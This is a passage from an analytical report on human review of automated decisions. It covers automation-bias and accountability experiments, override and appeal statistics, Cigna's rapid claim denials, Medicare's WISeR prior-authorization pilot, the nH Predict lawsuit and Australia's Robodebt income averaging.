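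What a reviewer has to answer for therefore matters. To be accurate, the students had to look at the gauges as well as the aid. A caseworker whose manager asks only how many claims she cleared that day is also accountable for her performance, but she has a reason to look at less evidence, because accepting the software's output is the quickest way to clear a claim.

The finding also gives some support to judging people by results. Participants became more careful when they had to answer for their overall performance, even without having to justify every step. But the experimenters could measure that performance because they knew which of the aid's instructions were wrong. An agency that never investigates its refusals has no comparable way to tell which reviewers let mistakes through.

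The psychologists defined accountability by its effect on a person's thinking, whereas Bovens defines it by the person's relation to a forum. In a passage that Wilkins quotes, they describe it as "pressure to attend to more information" and to combine that information in more complicated ways. A person could be accountable in either sense without being accountable in the other. For example, an anxious employee might feel the pressure even if no forum will ever question her.

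#### Pilots who already felt accountable

Results with professional pilots were less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated trips in modern cockpits and made some of them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. In a later analysis of the same data, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes the same association between feeling accountable and checking more in both students and commercial pilots.

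Conscientiousness may lead pilots both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. If so, an airline could not get the same benefit by telling careless pilots that they will have to explain themselves. Alternatively, an experimenter's demand for an explanation may add very little because pilots already answer for their passengers' lives. Benefit caseworkers might react more like the students if nobody has ever asked them to explain a decision, but these experiments did not test caseworkers.

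#### What later experiments found

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a test in which 52 students tried to tell friends from enemies in a simulated combat task. Their automated aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those whom the experimenters held accountable. The result agrees with the 2000 study and suggests that accountability is most useful when the software is poor.

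In both studies an experimenter was present as an authority figure, but caseworkers rarely work with one in the room. Wilkins therefore ran his own experiment without one. In it, 40 people played a computer game that involved sharing resources with an automated partner. He told half of them that he would interview them afterwards, and the other half that he was not collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in both the player's and the partner's scores.

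Wilkins rightly calls his results inconclusive. The two groups did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, so the promise of an interview may not have made anyone feel more accountable. Some of the difference in their results could also have come from the group that was not promised an interview, who had just heard that nobody was recording what they did and may have stopped trying.

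Telling people that they are responsible may not be enough to make them check a system's output carefully. In an experiment on managers' use of an AI-based dashboard, participants who were told about the system's possible errors checked its output more thoroughly, but those who were told about their own responsibility did not. Similarly, in Skitka's training experiment, teaching people about automation errors worked better than ordering them to verify everything. Employers who want more careful reviewers might therefore do better to show them the system's recent mistakes than to add a sentence about responsibility to their contracts.

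Wilkins cites a review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, who found that accountability usually helped most when people knew about it before they decided and did not know who their audience would be. An earlier experiment by Tetlock suggests why. People who expected to justify their opinion to someone with a different view either thought about it in a more complex way or shifted their position. A reviewer who knows that her manager likes the software can prepare to justify her decision by agreeing with the software, but she cannot prepare so easily for an appeal panel she has never met.

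#### Answering for outcomes or for reasoning

An institution could hold a reviewer accountable for whether she was right or for how well she reasoned. Researchers compared the two in a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand randomly assigned participants. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the others. Those accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those accountable for their reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, and observers who learned from them became more accurate.

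This is the best evidence here for accountability by results, although it did not test automation bias. It is also harder to apply to refusals than to forecasts, because forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, while a loan officer rarely learns whether someone she refused would have repaid. The bank can still ask her what evidence she looked at.

Accountability could also make reviewers too sceptical of good software. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, argue that people who expect to answer for a decision examine advice more critically and so notice more of the adviser's flaws. They cite research showing that people penalise algorithms for errors more than they penalise humans. If they are right, a 95% accuracy rate might reassure an accountable reviewer less than it should, because she would dwell on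 the other 5%. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment lost money by rejecting advice. A study that counts only how many wrong outputs reviewers accept would give a perfect score to a reviewer who rejected everything.

The evidence therefore favours telling reviewers in advance that they will have to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. But most of it comes from studies of students, and making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on them.

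### Who gets the blame

A reviewer may also care which mistakes other people will blame her for. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to judge an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. Some participants read that an AI system had found the problem, some that the AI had missed it too, and some that the radiologist had no AI.

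In the brain bleed case, nearly three-quarters of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed, compared with about 56% when there was no AI and half when the AI had also missed it. The cancer case showed the same pattern. The radiologist made the same mistake on the same scan in every version. Compared with having no AI, participants judged her clearly more harshly when the AI had been right, but not significantly more leniently when it had also been wrong.

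This could give radiologists a reason to follow AI even when they think it is wrong. Suppose a system flags 100 scans and half of the alarms are false. A radiologist dismisses 50 of them, 48 correctly and two incorrectly. The 48 correct dismissals spare patients unnecessary tests but never reach a court. The other two patients may sue, and a jury will hear that the AI had found their illness. If she expects this, she may start sending every flagged patient for more tests. Her recorded agreement with the AI would rise, although she would be using her own judgement less.

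Bernstein and his colleagues found that jurors tended to be more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. A performance metric can therefore help jurors judge one person's decision fairly. A juror who knows that half of the AI's alarms are false can see why a careful radiologist might dismiss one.

Officials do not seem to face quite the same problem. For *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-Makers* (2024), Adam Ozer, Philip Waggoner and Ryan Kennedy ran survey experiments in which Americans read about a judge who had agreed or disagreed with an algorithm's advice. Participants did not generally blame the judge more for rejecting the advice, or less for following it. Blame also did not differ significantly between advice from an algorithm and advice from other sources. This may be because people accept that a judge has the authority to decide but expect a radiologist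 to find what is on the scan, though the studies differed in too many other ways to be sure.

People are sometimes blamed for results they could hardly have changed. When a system is much more capable than its user, the user adds little to its performance. But managers and other outside observers may overestimate that contribution, and blame the user for a bad outcome even when trusting the system was the right decision. This is consistent with reviewers serving as a moral crumple zone. Green argues that oversight policies let vendors and agencies shift accountability for an algorithm's harms onto low-level operators.

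Observers' judgements also depend on what they are told and whom they are asked about. Bernstein's participants were asked only whether the radiologist had met her duty of care, not how to divide the blame between her, the hospital that set her workload and the company that sold the software. They also knew what the AI had found and what the radiologist had decided, which a real patient might struggle to find out if the hospital had not kept a record.

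### From an hour in the laboratory to a working life

Wilkins points out that most experiments on accountability are short and nobody knows how long the effects last. The students in the first flight experiment spent a little over an hour on the eight trials, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study made 12 choices, whereas a caseworker may use the same software for years. If reviewers were careful only for the first week, an agency would have to keep renewing the pressure.

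The effect could fade as people get used to it, or grow as it did in the forecasting tournament. Experience with errors could also matter, since other experiments on automation suggest that a failure changes people's behaviour more than a period of reliable operation does. A caseworker who once stopped a family's benefit by mistake might check every match for years afterwards, but only if somebody told her about the mistake.

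The experiments also differ from real use in how many errors they include, though this does not always make them unrealistic. Skitka's aid failed on 12 of 100 events, which sounds high for a commercial product, but when HMRC brought back a simplified payroll check, it restored payments for 22% of the Child Benefit matches under investigation. A sepsis alarm might miss far fewer patients, and staff who see a mistake once a year could be less prepared for it than students who see one every few minutes.

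Experimenters also give participants a reliable way to discover the error. The students, for example, could look at gauges that were always accurate. But HMRC's temporary staff suspended payments before any payroll check, so they may have had no evidence that a match was wrong, and following it was not necessarily automation bias. Restoring the payroll check would have helped more than training the staff to be more sceptical.

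Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, cite four conditions that a person must meet to oversee AI effectively. She must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise when to do so, be in control of herself (which an exhausted reviewer may not be), and be motivated to do the job properly. Experiments on accountability mostly test ways to change motivation, so we can learn little from them about a reviewer who fails to meet one of the other three conditions, however motivated she is.

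Monitoring software for long periods can be monotonous and stressful, which may reduce reviewers' motivation. Faas and colleagues held workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science checked an AI's grading of students' tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer anyway, and found this frustrating and ineffective.

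## Override, review-time and appeal records from working systems

Unlike an experimenter, an agency using an automated system doesn't know in advance which outputs are wrong, but it may have records of how often reviewers change an output, how long they spend on it, and what happens when someone appeals. These records can help show whether reviewers control decisions, but they are easy to misread.

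### What an override rate can show

In the earlier example, an agency's software refuses 1,100 of 10,000 benefit claims, 250 of them wrongly. If reviewers check every refusal before it takes effect and overturn 55, their override rate is 55 ÷ 1,100, or 5%. How much good they do depends on how many of those 55 claims the software had wrongly refused.

| How reviewers choose the 55 | Wrongful refusals overturned | Correct refusals overturned | Share of the 250 caught | Accuracy afterwards |
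|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only wrongful refusals | 55 | 0 | 22% | 96.55% |
| At random (average result) | 12.5 | 42.5 | 5% | 95.70% |
| Only correct refusals | 0 | 55 | 0% | 95.45% |

The override rate is 5% in every row. Reviewers who chose which refusals to override at random would correct only 12 or 13 wrongful ones, because 22.7% of refusals are wrong. They would also approve about 42 people with no right to the benefit, making the agency less accurate than if it had no reviewers.

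The override rate does limit how many errors reviewers can have corrected. With 55 overrides, they can have corrected at most 55 of the 250 wrongful refusals, so at least 195 entitled families remain unpaid. Correcting all 250 would require an override rate of at least 22.7%. An outsider who knows both the override rate and the share of refusals that are wrong can therefore tell that most of the errors got through, but not whether the reviewers lacked time, information or authority, or didn't try. By the standard of a 1999 compliance newsletter, which advised banks to consider an audit at an override rate of 5%, these reviewers overrode too many decisions.

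The agency can check how well its reviewers choose which refusals to overturn by investigating some of the refusals again. It learns most from the overturned ones, all of which were wrongful if the reviewers are skilled, compared with 22.7% if they chose at random. Of the refusals they let stand, 18.7% are wrongful if the reviewers are skilled and 22.7% if they chose at random, so an agency that checked only those would need a large sample to notice the difference.

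### Overrides in child protection, courts, hospitals and banks

Much of the best-known field research on overrides is several years old, so it is more useful as history than as a description of systems in 2026. Some of the researchers, though, could check whether the overrides were good decisions.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report about a child. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that staff disagreed with the score about a third of the time, according to researchers who had data from the county. Those disagreements could reflect good judgement or prejudice. Maria De-Arteaga and her colleagues were able to test this in 2020 because a technical fault had shown staff wrong scores in some cases. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if departing from it required a supervisor's approval.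 In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that staff had narrowed the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated, from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%.

In 2023, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang estimated that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. All of the judges had the authority to override it, so a court that reported only how often they did so would not show which ones did better than the algorithm.

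Override rates can also change over time. Kentucky made risk scores mandatory in bail decisions in 2011, and Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that judges changed their practice at first but gradually returned to their old habits. An override rate from the first few months would have exaggerated the scores' lasting influence.

A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In 2014, Karen Nanji and colleagues examined about 157,000 alerts to doctors treating outpatients and found that the doctors overrode 53% of them. The researchers judged about half of the overrides they checked to be appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 12% for advice about patients with poor kidney function to 92% for allergy warnings. A hospital's overall override rate also depends heavily on which alerts it uses.

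Override rates also depend on how much effort an override takes. A doctor can often dismiss an alert with a click, whereas a benefits officer who overturns a refusal may have to gather evidence and write up her reasons. The doctor's 53% therefore doesn't show ten times as much control as the officer's 5%, and the doctor may have dismissed some alerts without reading them.

Since 2018, many American mortgage lenders have had to report both what an automated underwriting system recommended and what they decided, so regulators could calculate how often the two differ. But the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau decided that year to leave the recommendation out of the data it publishes, so a refused borrower cannot do the same calculation.

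### Review times at Cigna

A reviewer who has no time to open a file cannot find a reason to disagree with the software. The American investigative news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed.

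Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system compares the test or treatment on a claim with a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepts it. If they don't match, the software marks the claim for denial. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without seeing any patient records, and one said it took ten seconds to do 50. Dividing the time doctors spent signing by the number of claims gives an average of 1.2 seconds per claim. If the former employees are right, that average overstates the time anyone spent considering a particular patient.

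Cigna tracked this work closely and sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared. Managers could have had excellent figures on speed and a named doctor for every denial. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received a signed letter refusing to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. He knew who had signed the denial, but if the former employees' account is right, that doctor had no information about him on which to base a different decision.

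Another Cigna doctor upheld the denial on appeal, saying van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after van Terheyden took the test, an independent reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. The reviewer, who used the medical record and could change the result, had decision control.

The people who wrote the list had far more control than the doctors who signed the letters. In 2014 Cigna considered adding to the list a test for nerve damage that it had previously paid for without review. Its staff estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna added the test, although its staff had acknowledged that doing so would create a "negative customer experience". Whoever approved the change decided thousands of future claims at once, but that person's name would not appear on the denial letters.

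#### The defence of fast review

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped create the list, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and that reviewing each one by hand would add to the cost of medicine. This is a fair argument if the decision depends only on the codes, because a doctor who read the file would reach the same conclusion and patients would pay for the doctor's time through their premiums. It is less convincing when the insurer denies a test as medically unnecessary, because medical necessity can depend on facts about the patient that the codes leave out.

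Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. According to a reporter on the story, interviewed on OPB, Oregon's public broadcaster, Cigna also said that automation left its doctors more time for complex cases and that denials should not cost patients extra if they used in-network providers. She agreed that the system automatically approved claims that matched the list, but said the investigation concerned the ones it denied. ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system approved, so its figures do not give a denial rate.

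Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued in federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, they argue that Cigna broke a state requirement for a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of claims. Their complaint repeats the 1.2-second average, so it should not count as a second measurement. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable". In 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

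Reviews much longer than 1.2 seconds can also be too short. A later ProPublica article, republished by the doctors' group PNHP, described Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for a prior authorization, an insurer's advance approval of a treatment. Some of Cigna's doctors complained that they could not do the job well in that time. Whether four minutes is enough depends on how much there is to read.

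A slow answer isn't evidence of a careful review either. Large insurers take about a day to answer a typical request for prior authorization, but the request could spend most of that day in a queue. To assess decision control, an outsider would need to know how long the reviewer had the file open and what was in it. Even then, the reviewer might have been working on another task while the file was open.

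### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

Through Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover people in Medicare, the American government's health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Almost all members need prior authorization, meaning the insurer's approval in advance, for some services. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, found that insurers fully or partly denied 7.7% of requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

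At these rates, about 115 of every 1,000 denials were appealed and 93 were reversed. The share of denials that were wrongful could be anywhere from about 9%, if all 885 unappealed denials were correct, to 98%, if all of them were wrong. Neither extreme is likely, but the appeal figures alone cannot show where the true share lies between them.

The 81% figure covers only denials that were appealed, so the share of unappealed denials that were wrong could be lower or higher. It would be lower if patients with strong cases and persistent doctors are more likely to appeal, as they may be. But some people with good cases don't appeal because they are too ill to fight an insurer or because they pay for the treatment themselves. Re-investigating a random sample of denials, as American states do for unemployment benefits, would include these people.

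The share of denials that were wrong could even be below 9%. KFF notes that an insurer may reverse a denial because the original request lacked a document. If a doctor forgets to attach a scan and sends it with the appeal, the insurer's reviewer may have been right both to deny the request and to approve it later. The share could also be above 98%, since some of the 22 denials that insurers upheld could have been wrong.

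The reversal rate here also depends on the denominator. The reversals are 81% of appeals, 9% of denials and about 0.7% of all requests that insurers decided.

#### Why insurers reverse their own denials

A high reversal rate could also mean that insurers want to avoid the next stage of appeal. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. According to KFF, a reversal by that reviewer hurts the plan's star rating, so an insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to grant them. The reviewer would then influence decisions in cases it never sees, but only for patients who appeal.

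More recent figures are consistent with this explanation. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. Unlike Medicare Advantage, Medicaid managed care and the marketplace have no automatic independent review. Their lower reversal rates could therefore reflect a weaker appeal process rather than better initial decisions, although the patients and services also differ.

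The 67% figure does not show that Medicare Advantage insurers became stricter on appeal after 2024, because the two analyses use different data. The large insurers denied 12% of standard requests in 2025, but the rules did not require them to publish how many people appealed, so the calculation for 1,000 denials cannot be repeated for that year. Without the number of appeals, a reported reversal rate of 0% could mean that an insurer rejected every appeal or that it received none.

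Averages also hide large differences between insurers. In 2024, people appealed only 1.6% of Kaiser's denials, and Kaiser reversed 51% of the appealed denials, or about eight of every 1,000 denials overall. Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed denials. Centene's higher rate could mean either that it makes worse initial decisions or that it treats appeals more generously.

American regulators introduced the new reporting requirements to promote "accountability for payer prior authorization practices". The figures help a regulator choose which insurers to question, but they combine all medical services apart from drugs. They also do not separate denials that began with software from those that began with a person. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. Without that information, the overall reversal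 rate is weak evidence about any one system, including nH Predict, an algorithm at the centre of a lawsuit against UnitedHealth.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has required prior authorization for few services. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot in six states, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR). Six private companies, one per state, use AI and other software to review requests for services such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to these companies.

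#### How the companies earn money

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from the federal agency that runs Medicare, sets out the payment for each denial that qualifies:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − WISeR discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is the average amount Medicare spends when a patient in the area receives the service. The discount is the share of claims for the service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, before the pilot. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's scores on measures such as accuracy and speed.

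If the benchmark is $2,000 and the discount is 10%, a company with the highest quality score receives $450 for a denial, and one with the lowest score receives $405. Neither earns anything for an approval. The higher-scoring company would make $45,000 from 100 qualifying denials, but the lower-scoring one would make $45,360 from 112. The quality multiplier alone therefore does little to deter a company that could earn more by denying more.

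The WISeR pilot has stronger safeguards. A company loses its payment if it approves a request that the doctor resubmits within 120 days, or if a later appeal succeeds. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, companies also bear the cost of every resubmission and receive at most one payment per patient for a given service, which gives them a reason to decide correctly the first time. CMS audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot.

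These rules penalise a company for wrongful denials that someone contests or an auditor finds. If the doctor gives up and no auditor looks at the case, a wrongful denial earns the company as much as a correct one. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot, quotes CMS's actuary as warning that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

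#### What the clinician does

Before a company denies a request on the software's recommendation, a licensed clinician must review it and confirm that it does not meet Medicare's criteria. This gives the clinician a chance to protect patients. Approvals do not need the same check. A doctor who resubmits a request can also ask to discuss it with a clinician who specialises in the condition.

Cigna's system also had a doctor sign each denial, so this step alone does not show how much control the clinician has. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports critics' concern that busy clinicians will defer to the software. It would help to know how long clinicians spend on each file and how often they reject a denial the software proposed.

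Some requests never reach the clinician. A company can dismiss a request because it is a duplicate or lacks a valid patient number, without considering whether the patient needs the treatment. Companies earn nothing for dismissals, but a patient waiting for an injection may not notice the difference between a dismissal and a denial. According to Healthcare Dive, lawmakers have asked CMS for the main reasons for dismissals, the number of decisions that changed after a discussion between clinicians, and the release date for its audits.

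CMS requires a denial letter to explain the decision in detail and describe how to resubmit the request, but it does not require the letter to name the clinician.

#### How a patient reaches an appeal

Patients and doctors cannot directly appeal a denial of prior authorization. The doctor has to provide the treatment anyway, submit a claim and wait for Medicare to deny it. The usual appeal rights apply only after that denial. A doctor who can't risk going unpaid for a $2,000 procedure will probably not do this, and the patient will never appear in the appeal statistics. WISeR's appeal reversal rate will therefore provide little information about patients who went without treatment. The number of successful resubmissions would be more informative.

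The newsletter describes Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington state with severe back pain. A WISeR company denied his steroid injection after three weeks, and getting it approved took another four. The company loses its payment when a denial like this is reversed, but the final record would show an approved request, and the reversal itself would not compensate him for seven weeks of pain.

#### What the first records show

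The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS to obtain records of the pilot. EFF's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of them. Two of the companies denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. Traditional Medicare denied 22.9% of requests under its older prior authorization rules in 2024. But CMS chose the WISeR services because it thought they were prone to waste, so a higher denial rate does not necessarily mean worse decisions. Doctors could also resubmit many of the requests after the companies reported these figures.

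Later denial rates will be hard to compare with the early ones. From July 2026 the companies were to exempt doctors who had made at least ten requests and had 90% or more approved. Suppose doctors who qualify for the exemption send 600 requests, of which a company denies 5%, and other doctors send 400, of which it denies 40%. The company's overall denial rate is 19%. Once it exempts the first group, the rate rises to 40%, even though the company treats the remaining requests as it did before.

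Approval rates can mislead in the same way. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company handling Ohio, told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request in the meantime. A 100% approval rate during that period would show only that nobody was reviewing the requests.

CMS's letters to the companies show more about who could get an answer. According to Hanson, CMS found that 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although companies were supposed to decide within three. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters at all. In Washington, Virtix had sent some blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its pattern of denials. A doctor who receives a blank letter knows the company said no but has no reasons to address when resubmitting.

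The New Jersey company took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. The Arizona company said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. The letters show CMS acting as a forum, since it demanded explanations and threatened to withhold payment from Innovaccer. The letters do not establish whether any patient lost necessary care. In feedback forms that EFF released, some doctors reported harm from the delays, including patients in tears while they waited for spinal procedures. One request in the records went unanswered for 83 days.

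The pilot has already reduced the use of the services it covers. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study that compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5%. The researchers could not tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. CMS could present the drop as success because it set out to reduce waste, but the total falls equally whether a patient gives up on a justified request or never needed the injection.

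## Court cases and inquiries into failed systems

Court cases and inquiries into failed systems can leave a much fuller record of who decided what than the denial counts a regulator can request from an insurer. A court can order the insurer to hand over internal documents, and a royal commission can question a minister under oath. Four well-documented cases are an American insurer's forecasts of nursing home stays, Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Michigan's search for unemployment fraud. The American insurer denies that its system failed, and its case is still in court.

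### nH Predict and the predicted discharge date

An older American who leaves hospital may need weeks of nursing or therapy in a skilled nursing facility. Several Medicare Advantage insurers pay naviHealth, which a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, to review these stays. Its software, nH Predict, predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

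In 2023 STAT, an American health news site, reported the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The software estimated that she would need 16.6 days of care. Her insurer, another client of naviHealth, stopped paying on the 17th day, although her medical notes recorded that she could not dress or use the bathroom without help. A judge ruled in her favour more than a year later.

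Later that year STAT reported that naviHealth's managers were tracking the gap between predicted and actual stays. They had told staff to keep stays within 3% of the prediction, and in 2023 they tightened the limit to 1%. For a predicted stay of 17 days, 3% is about 12 hours and 1% is about four. HEALTH CARE un-covered adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline, regardless of what the patient's doctor thought.

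A small gap between predicted and actual discharge dates is poor evidence that the predictions were good. Few families can pay for a nursing facility themselves for long, so if the insurer stops paying on the predicted day, many patients will leave at about that time. The prediction will then look accurate even if those patients needed another month.

#### Who makes the decision, according to the insurer

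UnitedHealth Group says doctors decide whether to deny care. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool that helps patients and staff plan future care. According to the memorandum, about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, work with patients and facilities and may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that a stay is medically necessary, one of about 122 doctors reviews the patient's clinical information and decides.

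If the company follows this procedure, every denial comes from a doctor with the authority to approve the stay instead, much as only an officer can refuse an applicant in Canada's visa system. But STAT's reporting about the targets could also be true, because the targets applied to coordinators, who choose which cases to send to a doctor. A coordinator under pressure to end a stay on day 17 can stop approving further days without formally denying anything. The number of doctors doesn't show whether the doctor then reviews the case carefully or hardly looks at it, like the Cigna doctors whom ProPublica's sources described.

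#### What the reversal rates cover

In their lawsuit over nH Predict, patients allege that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, patients would appeal two of every 1,000 denials, and the results wouldn't show whether the other 998 were right or wrong. Many people online have nevertheless repeated the 90% figure as a "90% error rate" for nH Predict.

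Federal inspectors have since published firmer numbers in HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 Medicare Advantage organisations in June 2024. The organisations denied 12% of requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the organisations reversed 95% of the denials appealed. At those rates, 1,000 denials would lead to 180 appeals and 171 reversals.

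NaviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. These figures are a reason to investigate naviHealth, but they don't measure the error rate of nH Predict. The inspectors looked at whether patients could enter a facility, while the lawsuit is mainly about when the insurer stopped paying for patients already there. The inspectors also did not establish how far software influenced the denials.

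The comparison between contractors was possible only because the inspectors asked for it. They recommended that Medicare's administrators regularly collect data on individual requests, including which contractor handled each one. The administrators did not clearly accept or reject the inspectors' three other recommendations, one of which was to find out why denial rates differed so much.

#### The lawsuit

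Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued the company in November 2023. Payerchin's *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* reported at the time that the case could involve thousands of people in 21 states.

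Judge John Tunheim dismissed much of the case because federal Medicare law overrides many state-law claims, but he let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the remaining question is whether the company kept that promise. The court may therefore have to determine who actually made them, which the company's performance figures cannot show.

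In March 2026, more than two years after the patients sued, the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works and, in the court's words, "whether it was designed to supplant physician decision-making". National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) says the company must also disclose documents about its oversight of AI. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, it must name the doctors and coordinators involved in denials for 300 patients.

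The two reports differ on whether UnitedHealth must produce the evidence most relevant to the 1% target. National Law Review reports that the court refused the request about staff incentives, but Becker's lists staff evaluations and pay records among the documents the company must produce.

The patients suing UnitedHealth argue that they overpaid for their insurance because they paid for reviews by professionals but got reviews by an algorithm. UnitedHealth wanted to add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). On 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed this and gave the patients until 14 October to disclose their experts. The court has not yet decided whether the case can proceed as a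 class action, or whether software took the doctors' place. In the lawsuit against Cigna, patients want to represent a class of 3 million (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026).

### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment benefit by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office's earnings figures covered a longer period, often a whole year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the two sets of records to find people it had overpaid. If someone did not explain a difference or could not find old payslips, the software divided the annual earnings equally between the fortnights.

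Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then loses her job and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no earnings while on benefits. To keep the sums simple, suppose benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
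| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due according to the average | Not applicable | A$50 |

The software calculates that the department overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, and she gets a bill for A$5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings, but people who move in and out of work are the most likely to claim unemployment benefit.

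Before Robodebt, staff treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate and could ask employers for records. Robodebt instead left claimants to prove that a debt was wrong, which let the department increase its checks from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

#### Savings that depended on averaging

The Australian government expected to recover about A$1.5 billion through the Robodebt scheme, according to *Отчет Королевской комиссии по схеме Robodebt*, a Russian-language report by the broadcaster SBS. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that the proposed method was unlawful. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 mentioned neither income averaging nor the need to change the law.

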